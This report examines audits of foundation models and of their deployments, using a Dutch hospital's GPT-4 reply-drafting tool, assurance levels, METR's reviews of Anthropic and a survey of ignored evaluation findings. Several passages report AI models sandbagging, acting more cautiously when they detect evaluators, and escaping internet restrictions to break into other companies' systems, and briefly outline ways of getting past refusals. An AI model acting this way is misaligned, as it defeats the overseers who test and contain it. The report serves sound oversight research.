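# Audits of foundation models and audits of their deployments: who can carry them out and who is left out

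## Foundation models, the applications built on them, and what an audit is

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. The company that trains it, called its developer, supplies it to other companies, which build products on it for hospitals, employers, banks and schools. A handful of developers now supply the models for a very large number of products. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) refers to millions of downstream systems.

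In an audit, an independent examiner systematically checks evidence against claims or standards and reports the result to the people who rely on it. A model-level audit examines the foundation model itself and sometimes also the company that develops it. A deployment-level audit examines one application in the setting where it is used, including its users, data, procedures and effects.

### From the developer to the patient

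In spring 2024 the University Medical Center Groningen, a Dutch academic hospital, let its doctors use drafts from GPT-4, a language model, to answer patients' messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement in enough detail to trace the model's path from start to finish.

OpenAI, the developer, trained GPT-4. A language model first learns to continue passages from a huge collection of text. The developer then adjusts its behaviour, often using human ratings of its answers. Most of what the model can do in medicine or in Dutch comes from this training.

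Microsoft hosted the model on its cloud service. Epic Systems, which makes the hospital's patient records software, was the downstream developer, meaning a company that fine-tunes a foundation model or builds a product on it. In Epic's product, a smaller model sorted each incoming message into one of four categories (general, results, medications, paperwork). Each category had its own prompt, or set of instructions. The software combined this prompt with the patient's message and selected facts from the chart, such as age, allergies, medication list and upcoming appointments. GPT-4 then produced a draft from the combined text.

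The hospital was the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI application in its own work, and it contributed people and working procedures. Doctors had to complete an online course before they got the tool. They could start from the draft or from a blank reply, but the software did not let them send a draft straight to the patient. Before the launch, medical and technical experts from several centres had rewritten the prompts three to six times, testing each version on at least 20 old messages per category. Six physicians then tested the tool for three months in a dummy system. One early draft gave "hearing loss" in Dutch as "no ears", and the team fixed this by changing the prompts.

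The last group is the affected people, whom an application's output is about or addressed to, whether or not they use the application themselves. Here they were the patients. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 58% of them. In more than half of those cases, the final text matched the draft by less than a tenth, so only about a quarter of all the replies relied much on GPT-4's draft. With the same model and prompts, oncologists started from the draft in 21% of their replies and neurologists in 95%.

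Other applications have layers that do not appear in the Groningen account. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, sketch an app that summarises doctors' visits, whose maker takes a language model from one organisation and fine-tunes it on data from two unrelated hospitals. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, sort what happens to a model along the way into five kinds of change:

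- added information or abilities, such as documents that the software retrieves and puts before the model
- altered behaviour, through fine-tuning or through a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request)
- details about the individual user, such as earlier conversations
- restrictions, such as filters that block certain questions or answers
- presentation, such as a fixed format for replies

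It is hard to isolate how much these layers matter, but a result from radiation oncology is suggestive. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing where each draft came from. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from set-ups the institution managed itself averaged 4.27 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epic's tool may have run on a weaker model, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the layers around the model. But the difference between the two models in the institution's set-up was not statistically significant, which hints that the set-up accounted for much of the gap.

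Neumann and Singh point out that each organisation in such a chain can usually see and control only the parts it manages. In Groningen the doctors could not read the prompts, and an agreement with Epic bars the researchers from publishing them. OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4 but, like Microsoft and other outside companies, could not read the patients' messages. The doctors could read the messages but did not know how the model had been trained.

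### Evaluation, self-assessment and audit

"Evaluation" is the broadest of the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and separates it from verification, which confirms whether one specific claim is true. The Groningen study is an evaluation. It is also a self-assessment, an examination that an organisation makes of its own system, since several of its authors work at the hospital. That doesn't make it a bad study, and it candidly reports that the drafts saved no time overall, but a patient or an inspector who wanted an outside assessment of the tool would need another source.

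*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the results to relevant stakeholders. According to Davis and colleagues, auditors in aircraft certification come from outside, follow a standard, and gather evidence at the level where the fault would occur, so checking for a fault of the whole system requires testing the whole system. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks one or more of these features.

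The term "audit" is most often vague about who does the auditing. An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, and outsiders carry out an external one. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses a finer division, which fits the Groningen chain well. OpenAI testing GPT-4 would be a first-party audit. The hospital checking whether Epic's product meets the terms of their contract would be a second-party audit, because a customer has its own stake in the outcome. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the audited organisation nor its customers.

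Consultants whom the audited company pays are hard to classify. Some people call them third parties, but *Outsider Oversight* notes that the payment may disqualify their work as external oversight. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter. It counts work by outside contractors without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest as internal auditing, which it treats as a form of self-assessment. That seems the right place to draw the line, because hiring another firm does not by itself make an audit independent.

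According to *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), internal auditors risk a conflict of interest, while outside auditors may not get the data they need. The paper uses "assurance" for a voluntary, constructive review of both how an organisation builds a system and what the system produces, and "audit" for after-the-fact checks of results. Mökander and colleagues use "audit" for both, which is more useful here because an audit of a developer has to cover the company's processes.

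Audits also differ in timing. An audit before release can catch a problem before it harms anyone, but the auditor has to guess the conditions in which the system will be used. After release, an auditor can examine the system once or monitor it continuously. When Mökander and colleagues surveyed existing procedures, most were one-time checks, which are poorly suited to products whose prompts and underlying models keep changing.

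A compliance audit compares a system with a fixed standard or law, while a risk audit is an open-ended search for what could go wrong. Compliance audits are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the same developer supplies hospitals and banks, which must follow different rules. Mökander and colleagues therefore assign mainly risk audits to the developer and its model, and add compliance audits for the application.

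Each of these audits needs an evaluation boundary, which specifies the version, configuration, purpose, users and setting its finding applies to. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) work out such boundaries for independent verification organisations, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set requirements. They argue that a finding should not automatically apply to another workplace, user group or version. In their example, one model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, and perhaps only the screening warrants an independent check.

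### What an auditor may examine

What an auditor can find depends heavily on access. The usual terms for it come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, for inputs of the auditor's choosing | Test questions, hand-made attempts to provoke failures |
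| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use those signals as a guide |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training sets), with freedom to fine-tune it | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, searches for dormant harmful abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Scrutiny of data and methods, better-aimed tests |

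Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, not simply the next level up. An auditor might have every document about a model and never run it, or have the weights and know nothing about the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system being audited. Casper and colleagues do not dispute that this access is useful, but they object to relying on it alone. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, and that an auditor who can only query the system cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

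A newer scheme adds time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, rate model access, information about the model, and the length of the evaluation separately. They then define three overall levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might do for a minor update.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a significant jump in capability.
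- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step-change in capability or for cases where the decision to deploy hangs on the result.

In their view, the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Practice has lagged behind. For example, two outside evaluators, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

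"White-box" means different things in different papers. Brundage and colleagues include access to the training data, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access. Mökander and colleagues extend the term to a company's premises, paperwork and staff. An access label also means little unless it names the system being accessed. An auditor with black-box access to GPT-4 learns nothing about Epic's prompts. With black-box access to the Groningen tool, the same auditor would see the prompts' effects mixed with other effects, but would still not know how a tired doctor treats the draft at the end of a shift.

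### The three-layered blueprint

The best-known plan for fitting the various audits together is the one that Mökander and colleagues published in 2023. It has three layers.

**Governance audits** examine the developer's organisational procedures, lines of responsibility, and management of quality and risk. They need the deepest access, including access to staff and confidential documents.

**Model audits** examine the foundation model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to an application. Auditors need much the same access to the model and its training data as the developer has, but they do not need to inspect the rest of the company.

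**Application audits** examine products built on the model. They check whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended, then assess its effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of all developers and apply application audits more selectively.

Each layer of auditing is supposed to inform the others. A model audit lists the model's limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the product accounts for them. Records of what goes wrong in use go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that someone there acts on them.

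Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) argue in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* that auditors should examine the model as well as its applications, even if harm happens in the applications. They call the choice between the two a false dichotomy, because the developer can best manage some risks, such as those in the choice of training data. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. But they also expect particular high-risk settings to need deployment-level assessments, so neither group proposes model audits as a substitute for other audits.

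The blueprint is less detailed about application audits. It suggests that application auditors can typically manage with black-box access and public information. In Groningen, that would have left out the prompts, which nobody may publish, and the hospital's procedures. The blueprint also exempts downstream developers from governance audits, for the practical reason that there are too many of them. The field had done little to fill the gap by late 2024, when Davis and colleagues searched the literature. Out of 4,259 documents, they found 58 on audits that go beyond the model to examine how the parts of a system work together, and about two-thirds of those proposed a method without applying an existing one.

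The blueprint also left open who should conduct the audits. Mökander and colleagues insisted that the auditors be independent third parties and listed five possible hosts, from private firms to an international body, but did not choose among them. The 2024 version set the question aside again.

### Whether one audit can replace another

Who carries out an audit matters most when another organisation wants to rely on it. A hospital or a regulator would save a great deal of effort if one audit of a foundation model could replace separate audits of every product built on it.

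Two questions are whether the developer's own audit, strictly a self-assessment, can replace an audit by the deployer or the regulator, and whether an independent audit of the model can.

People often conflate who carries out an audit with whether it examines the model or its deployment, but settling one question may not settle the other. A developer auditing its own model has a conflict of interest because it has a product to sell and a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An independent auditor can remove that conflict. But even a completely honest audit of GPT-4, whether by OpenAI or by an independent auditor with access to every weight and document, would not have shown what Epic's prompts contained, or that the neurologists in Groningen would start from the model's draft nearly every time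 and the oncologists hardly ever.

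## What an audit of a foundation model and its developer can establish

An audit of GPT-4 and OpenAI could have answered questions that nobody at the Groningen hospital could investigate, such as whether GPT-4 repeats private text from its training data or how OpenAI decided the model was ready for release. The most detailed plans for such audits concern frontier AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

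The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, gives outside assessors a supporting role. These assessors can confirm a developer's safety claims, apply independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also judge the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. As of December 2025 they knew of no audit that did all this, so their procedure is partly a proposal.

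### From the contract to the report

The audit starts with a contract that sets its scope and aims. Brundage and colleagues name four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interactions with the system, such as emotional dependence. Ideally the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. The auditor should still be free to widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up.

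Next, the developer gives the auditor access to its models and records. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including internal research models and variants for particular customers, and an auditor who sees only the flagship could miss a riskier one. The auditor also needs a version without the usual safety training and filters, to find out what the model could do if those protections failed. The records include incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs.

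An auditor may not learn much from documents alone. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026).

The auditor measures a model's capabilities with questions and practical tasks that the developer has not seen, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Models now carry out long tasks with tools, so an auditor who doesn't supply the tools and enough computing power will underestimate them. Some models may also score below their real ability on dangerous tasks, which researchers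 call sandbagging. The developer promises not to look at the tests or train on them, so that they stay useful for the next audit. The auditor can also plant unusual strings of text in the tests. If a later model reproduces those strings, it was probably trained on the tests.

To test robustness and safeguards, the auditor acts as an attacker. They might reword a forbidden request, split it into harmless-looking parts or hide it in a document, and record how much effort it takes to get past the model's refusals and then the filters around it. Brundage and colleagues want these attacks to be strong, since a filter that stops ordinary users may not stop a determined one.

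Mökander and colleagues count the leakage of training data, a privacy risk, among the main hazards of language models. An auditor who has a sample of the training data can test for leakage directly by giving the model the opening of a document and comparing its continuation with the original. Without the data, the auditor has to guess which texts the model might have memorised.

The auditor compares the company's written policy with what people actually did. For a given release, the auditor might collect the checklist, the log of staff concerns and the record of the final decision, then ask people in the safety, security and product teams how the decision was made. Rerunning a sample of the developer's own tests can show whether the developer reported only favourable results.

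Auditors check security separately, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the filters that the auditor tested. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. The auditor can also compare the company's use of computing power with the training runs it has declared, which might reveal an undeclared model. Brundage and colleagues admit that this accounting is technically hard and that auditors doing shallower audits will probably have to accept the company's figures.

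They want the audit to cover the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, where a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but still contribute to harm once someone connects it to other software and lets it carry out many steps.

The audit report states the scope, what the auditor left out and why, how much assurance the audit gives, the conclusions and the reasoning. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections go on record. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full report, while everyone else, including a hospital choosing a product, gets a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the model version or safety settings it was based on change materially.

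### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an audit can establish depends on how long it lasts, what the auditor may see and how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues combine these into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Unlike the access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, which cover the auditor's access and time, AALs also cover how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company.

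| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Now |
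| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, full safety documentation, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, major undeclared training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
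| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An assurance level measures confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

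Brundage and colleagues give sample conclusions for each level, and these differ a lot in strength. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that it had reproduced the company's own tests and that staff had followed the release procedure for one launch. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out undeclared training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its findings should hold up even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

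They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

AAL-1 is a low standard. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because the auditor accepts most company statements at face value. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examples. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, read drafts of Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. The review was more than a self-assessment, but a buyer who hears only that a model "passed an audit" can't tell whether the auditor spent years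 inside the company or a few weeks reading its drafts.

### What black-box testing misses

Nearly two years after Casper and colleagues criticised reliance on black-box access, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user, though a few got early or deeper access.

Suppose a model fails badly on one in a million requests. An auditor who tries 10,000 typical requests has about a 99% chance of seeing no failure, but a product that handles ten million such requests will produce about ten failures. Black-box testing can therefore prove that a fault exists, but it gives only weak evidence that rare faults are absent. Deliberate attacks improve the odds of finding them, especially with white-box access.

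Models may also behave differently for auditors, which is a newer difficulty. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer apparent employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems, and says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

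Testing from outside also leaves out how developers use models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, during internal testing, got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The weaknesses were in OpenAI's monitoring and containment, which nobody can examine by sending questions to a model.

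### Giving auditors deeper access securely

Developers have good reason to be cautious about giving auditors access to a model's weights, because an auditor who can copy the weights could leak them, and so could anyone who steals the auditor's password. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees the questions can train the model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore treats confidentiality as a problem for both parties.

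The most systematic treatment of the security risks comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, who drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. They distinguish six types of access, ranging from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. For each type, they rate the severity of seven risks:

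- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- theft of the evaluator's login credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended

They then propose technical, procedural and contractual controls and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. This could make refusals easier to challenge, because a developer would have to say which risk it was worried about and why the matching control wasn't enough. However, the scheme covers only evaluators of closed models, and leaves out government regulators and assessments of whether deployed products meet a particular sector's rules.

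An auditor can test a developer's model inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer chip, without either party seeing the other's material. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials have so far involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. Simpler arrangements, such as giving the auditor a monitored laptop or a controlled room at the company, already work in other industries.

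Charnock and colleagues go further and propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work in the developer's offices with access like an employee's. They want the evaluators to stay continuously, see whatever the company's own risk staff see and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If the developer refuses a request for information, it should tell the evaluators why. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators. Full-time presence would bring the duration of these assessments close to AAL-3, though evaluators who share an office with the staff may find it harder to stay independent of them.

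### What audits of developers have found

METR ran the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on its computers, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That is a good result for so little work, and testing the public product couldn't have produced it.

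That summer METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, with less satisfactory access. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

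An auditor's request for records can expose a problem before the auditor has examined anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some relevant records. Staff found a fourth incident in those records in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

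METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In these reviews, METR has mostly accepted the conclusion but criticised the argument for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. But METR thought the report's evidence did not establish this, and based its own conclusion partly on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

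Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, was more structured. Its section on misalignment (models acting on goals that their developers did not intend) sets out eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. An auditor can test these claims one by one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and they found the report far from sufficient to rule out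 misalignment with confidence. If limited capabilities keep the risk low, the finding may not hold for the next model.

Deeper access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

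Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature here, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims partly meet this objection, but an auditor can't check "very unlikely" against a record. Cotra's point seems right for forecasts of catastrophe but less so for much of the rest of an audit. An auditor with enough access can already settle whether staff followed the release procedure, or whether a filter stops a known attack.

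### What developers did about outside findings

Audits are of limited use if nobody acts on their findings. Brundage and colleagues cite encouraging cases in which government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before a model's release and the developers dealt with them in time.

A much larger survey is less encouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Stephen Casper and three co-authors for the Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

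The researchers kept 211 findings that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate public response that the company explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of them, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

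Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as having no response, because the survey counts a developer that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, as not having responded. Some may keep quiet to avoid publicizing a security weakness. The survey also covers many kinds of outside evaluation, few of which would qualify as audits under a strict definition. A company may take an auditor it has invited more seriously than an academic paper.

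A hospital that reads about a fault in the model behind its software usually can't find out from public sources whether the developer has fixed it. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and classes 68% of the evaluations as internal.

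### The case for auditing upstream

Brundage and colleagues choose to start with the developer, "upstream" of the companies that build on its models, mainly because one repair there can reach many products. If an auditor finds that a model leaks private data and the developer fixes it, every product that uses the repaired model benefits. Finding and patching the same fault separately in thousands of products would take far more work, and many of their makers could only hide it behind a filter.

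A single shared audit would also mean that each customer doesn't have to examine the model, which helps customers with little AI expertise the most. An auditor who works with several developers can compare their safeguards and share what works.

They also argue that a downstream audit isn't fully credible without a model audit. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluating an AI tool where people use it requires information from the developer that is rarely available. Without a model audit, an audit of the product is weaker but still has value. Someone testing Epic's drafting tool could have found the "no ears" mistranslation without knowing anything about GPT-4's training, but would have had little chance of finding a very rare failure or learning how carefully OpenAI checks a new version before customers get it.

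But the leverage argument holds only if the auditor looks for the faults that matter downstream, the developer fixes them, and customers move to the repaired version. The Belfer figures suggest that outsiders often can't confirm even the fix. So far the deepest access has gone to evaluators studying catastrophic risk and the developers' internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues keep a similar focus in their three priorities for embedded assessments: monitoring of internal agents, controls on those agents, and model alignment. A hospital can't learn from any of this whether a model describes symptoms correctly in Dutch. Brundage and colleagues do mention false medical information as a failure that developers should prevent, but they concentrate on harm that is large in scale or very serious.

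They expect high-risk settings to need their own assessments, and they say that they do not discuss audits of companies that only deploy or integrate other developers' systems. A company that trains a frontier model further, or adds a major feature such as tool use, counts as a developer if this significantly extends what the model can do. Epic's work on the drafting tool probably does not meet that definition, and the hospital only used the product. Audits that followed this definition would have examined OpenAI, but not Epic, which wrote the prompts, or the hospital, whose doctors sent the replies.

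## Why a model's audit results may not hold in an application

Suppose an auditor had measured how often GPT-4 answers medical questions wrongly and published a single average error rate. Even if the auditor had made no mistakes, the Groningen hospital couldn't have assumed that its own error rate would be the same, because the average depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model.

### The same model with a different mix of cases

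An average error rate is a weighted sum. For each type of case, multiply its share of all cases by the error rate on that type, then add up the results:

average error = (share of type 1 × error on type 1) + (share of type 2 × error on type 2) + ...

As an invented illustration, take a model that gets 1% of common cases wrong and 20% of rare ones. Rare cases make up 5% of the auditor's test, so the auditor finds an error rate of

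0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

A specialist clinic then uses the same model, but 60% of its patients are rare cases. Its error rate is

0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 20% = 12.4%,

more than six times the auditor's figure.

If the auditor publishes the error rate for each type of case, the clinic can calculate its own expected error rate from its mix of cases, which it can't do from the average alone. A model that got every common case right and 39% of rare cases wrong would also have a 1.95% error rate on the auditor's test, but its error rate at the clinic would be 23.4%. A model with the same error rate on both types would have a 1.95% error rate in both places.

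A breakdown of error rates by type of case helps only if it includes the type that matters to the customer, and an auditor of a general-purpose model can't foresee every customer's cases. Recalculating the overall error rate from the breakdown also assumes that the rate for each type stays the same once another company has built a product around the model, which is often untrue.

### How added components change the result

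Neumann and Singh use the word "cascade" for the way the components of an AI system act on one another through their inputs and outputs. One component can amplify, dampen or cancel the effect of another. Their example is an imaginary chatbot that a company provides to support its employees' mental health:

1. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed.
2. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
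3. An outside AI service judges whether this is a mental health crisis, and its answer is yes.
4. The company's server receives a crisis intervention plan.
5. A language model receives the plan and the background, and writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis.
6. The employee gets the reply, and the company now has a formal report of a high-priority case.

A passing remark about stress has become a personnel matter, though no component is clearly at fault. The database returned relevant messages. The outside service may judge most inputs correctly, but here the added messages made the remark look worse. An auditor who tested the language model alone would see sensible replies to crisis plans. Someone auditing the whole chatbot might notice that it produces too many reports, but couldn't tell from the outputs alone which component to fix.

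Neumann and Singh borrow a metaphor that likens an AI supply chain to a blended soup more than a salad, because its components often can't be separated and tested individually. Publishing a model's weights does not fully solve this when the software around the model is still closed. The number of components an observer can distinguish also depends on their access. An outside auditor sees a content moderation service as one component, while its maker sees a model, filters and queues for human review.

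The chain can also vary from one request to the next. If the outside service had answered no, the employee's message would have passed through different components. AI agents assemble part of the chain while they are running. An agent might search for a service that suits its task, choose one and send it data, so two runs of the same task could involve different suppliers. When several agents work together, each one's choices affect what the others do next. An evaluation boundary that names a fixed configuration is hard to set for such systems.

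The cascade paper contains no experiments, but its two authors had already helped to measure the effect of one component, the system prompt. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, defined by traits such as religion, politics, health and sexuality. They put this information either in the system prompt, which the deployer writes and the user normally can't see, or in the user's own message.

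In the first experiment, each model described every group to every kind of user, and a program scored how negative each description was. The researchers measured how much each group's score varied with the user's identity. In five of the six models, it varied more when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in a user message, with the largest difference in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, that model described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo, but when the user said so in a message, it gave a neutral account of people who take ideas from both sides.

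The second experiment used 40 scenarios in which the model ranked four cases by priority, for example for an organ transplant. The user was only asking for the ranking, so their identity should have been irrelevant. But Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user gave the same information.

The two conditions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity, and the user's message did not, so the extra instruction may explain part of the effect. This hardly matters to an auditor, because two sentences that a deployer might plausibly write changed how the model described people and ranked cases, and a test without them would have missed the change. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may react differently, which is a reason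 to test again with the deployer's actual prompt.

### Who answers for the whole chain

If the sorting model in Groningen had filed a question about medication under paperwork, GPT-4 would have received the wrong instructions and might have written a poor draft. OpenAI could point out that GPT-4 had followed its instructions, Epic could point out that a doctor had approved the reply, and the doctor could point out that nobody had shown them the instructions.

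Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that it is increasingly normal for several organisations, linked by flows of data, to jointly produce a result that none of them produces alone. They call the limit to how far along the chain any one participant can see the "accountability horizon". Accountability is harder still when chains cross borders, because companies can take advantage of differences between countries' laws. A review of the paper on the legal site Jotwell notes that most proposed rules assume some entity controls the system's inputs, structure or outputs, but often no single entity can legitimately be held to account.

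*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why a regulated company that uses AI may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of two suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. This last case is the most difficult for auditors, because the risk would remain even if every supplier published everything it knew. The paper suggests dividing responsibility according to what each organisation contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

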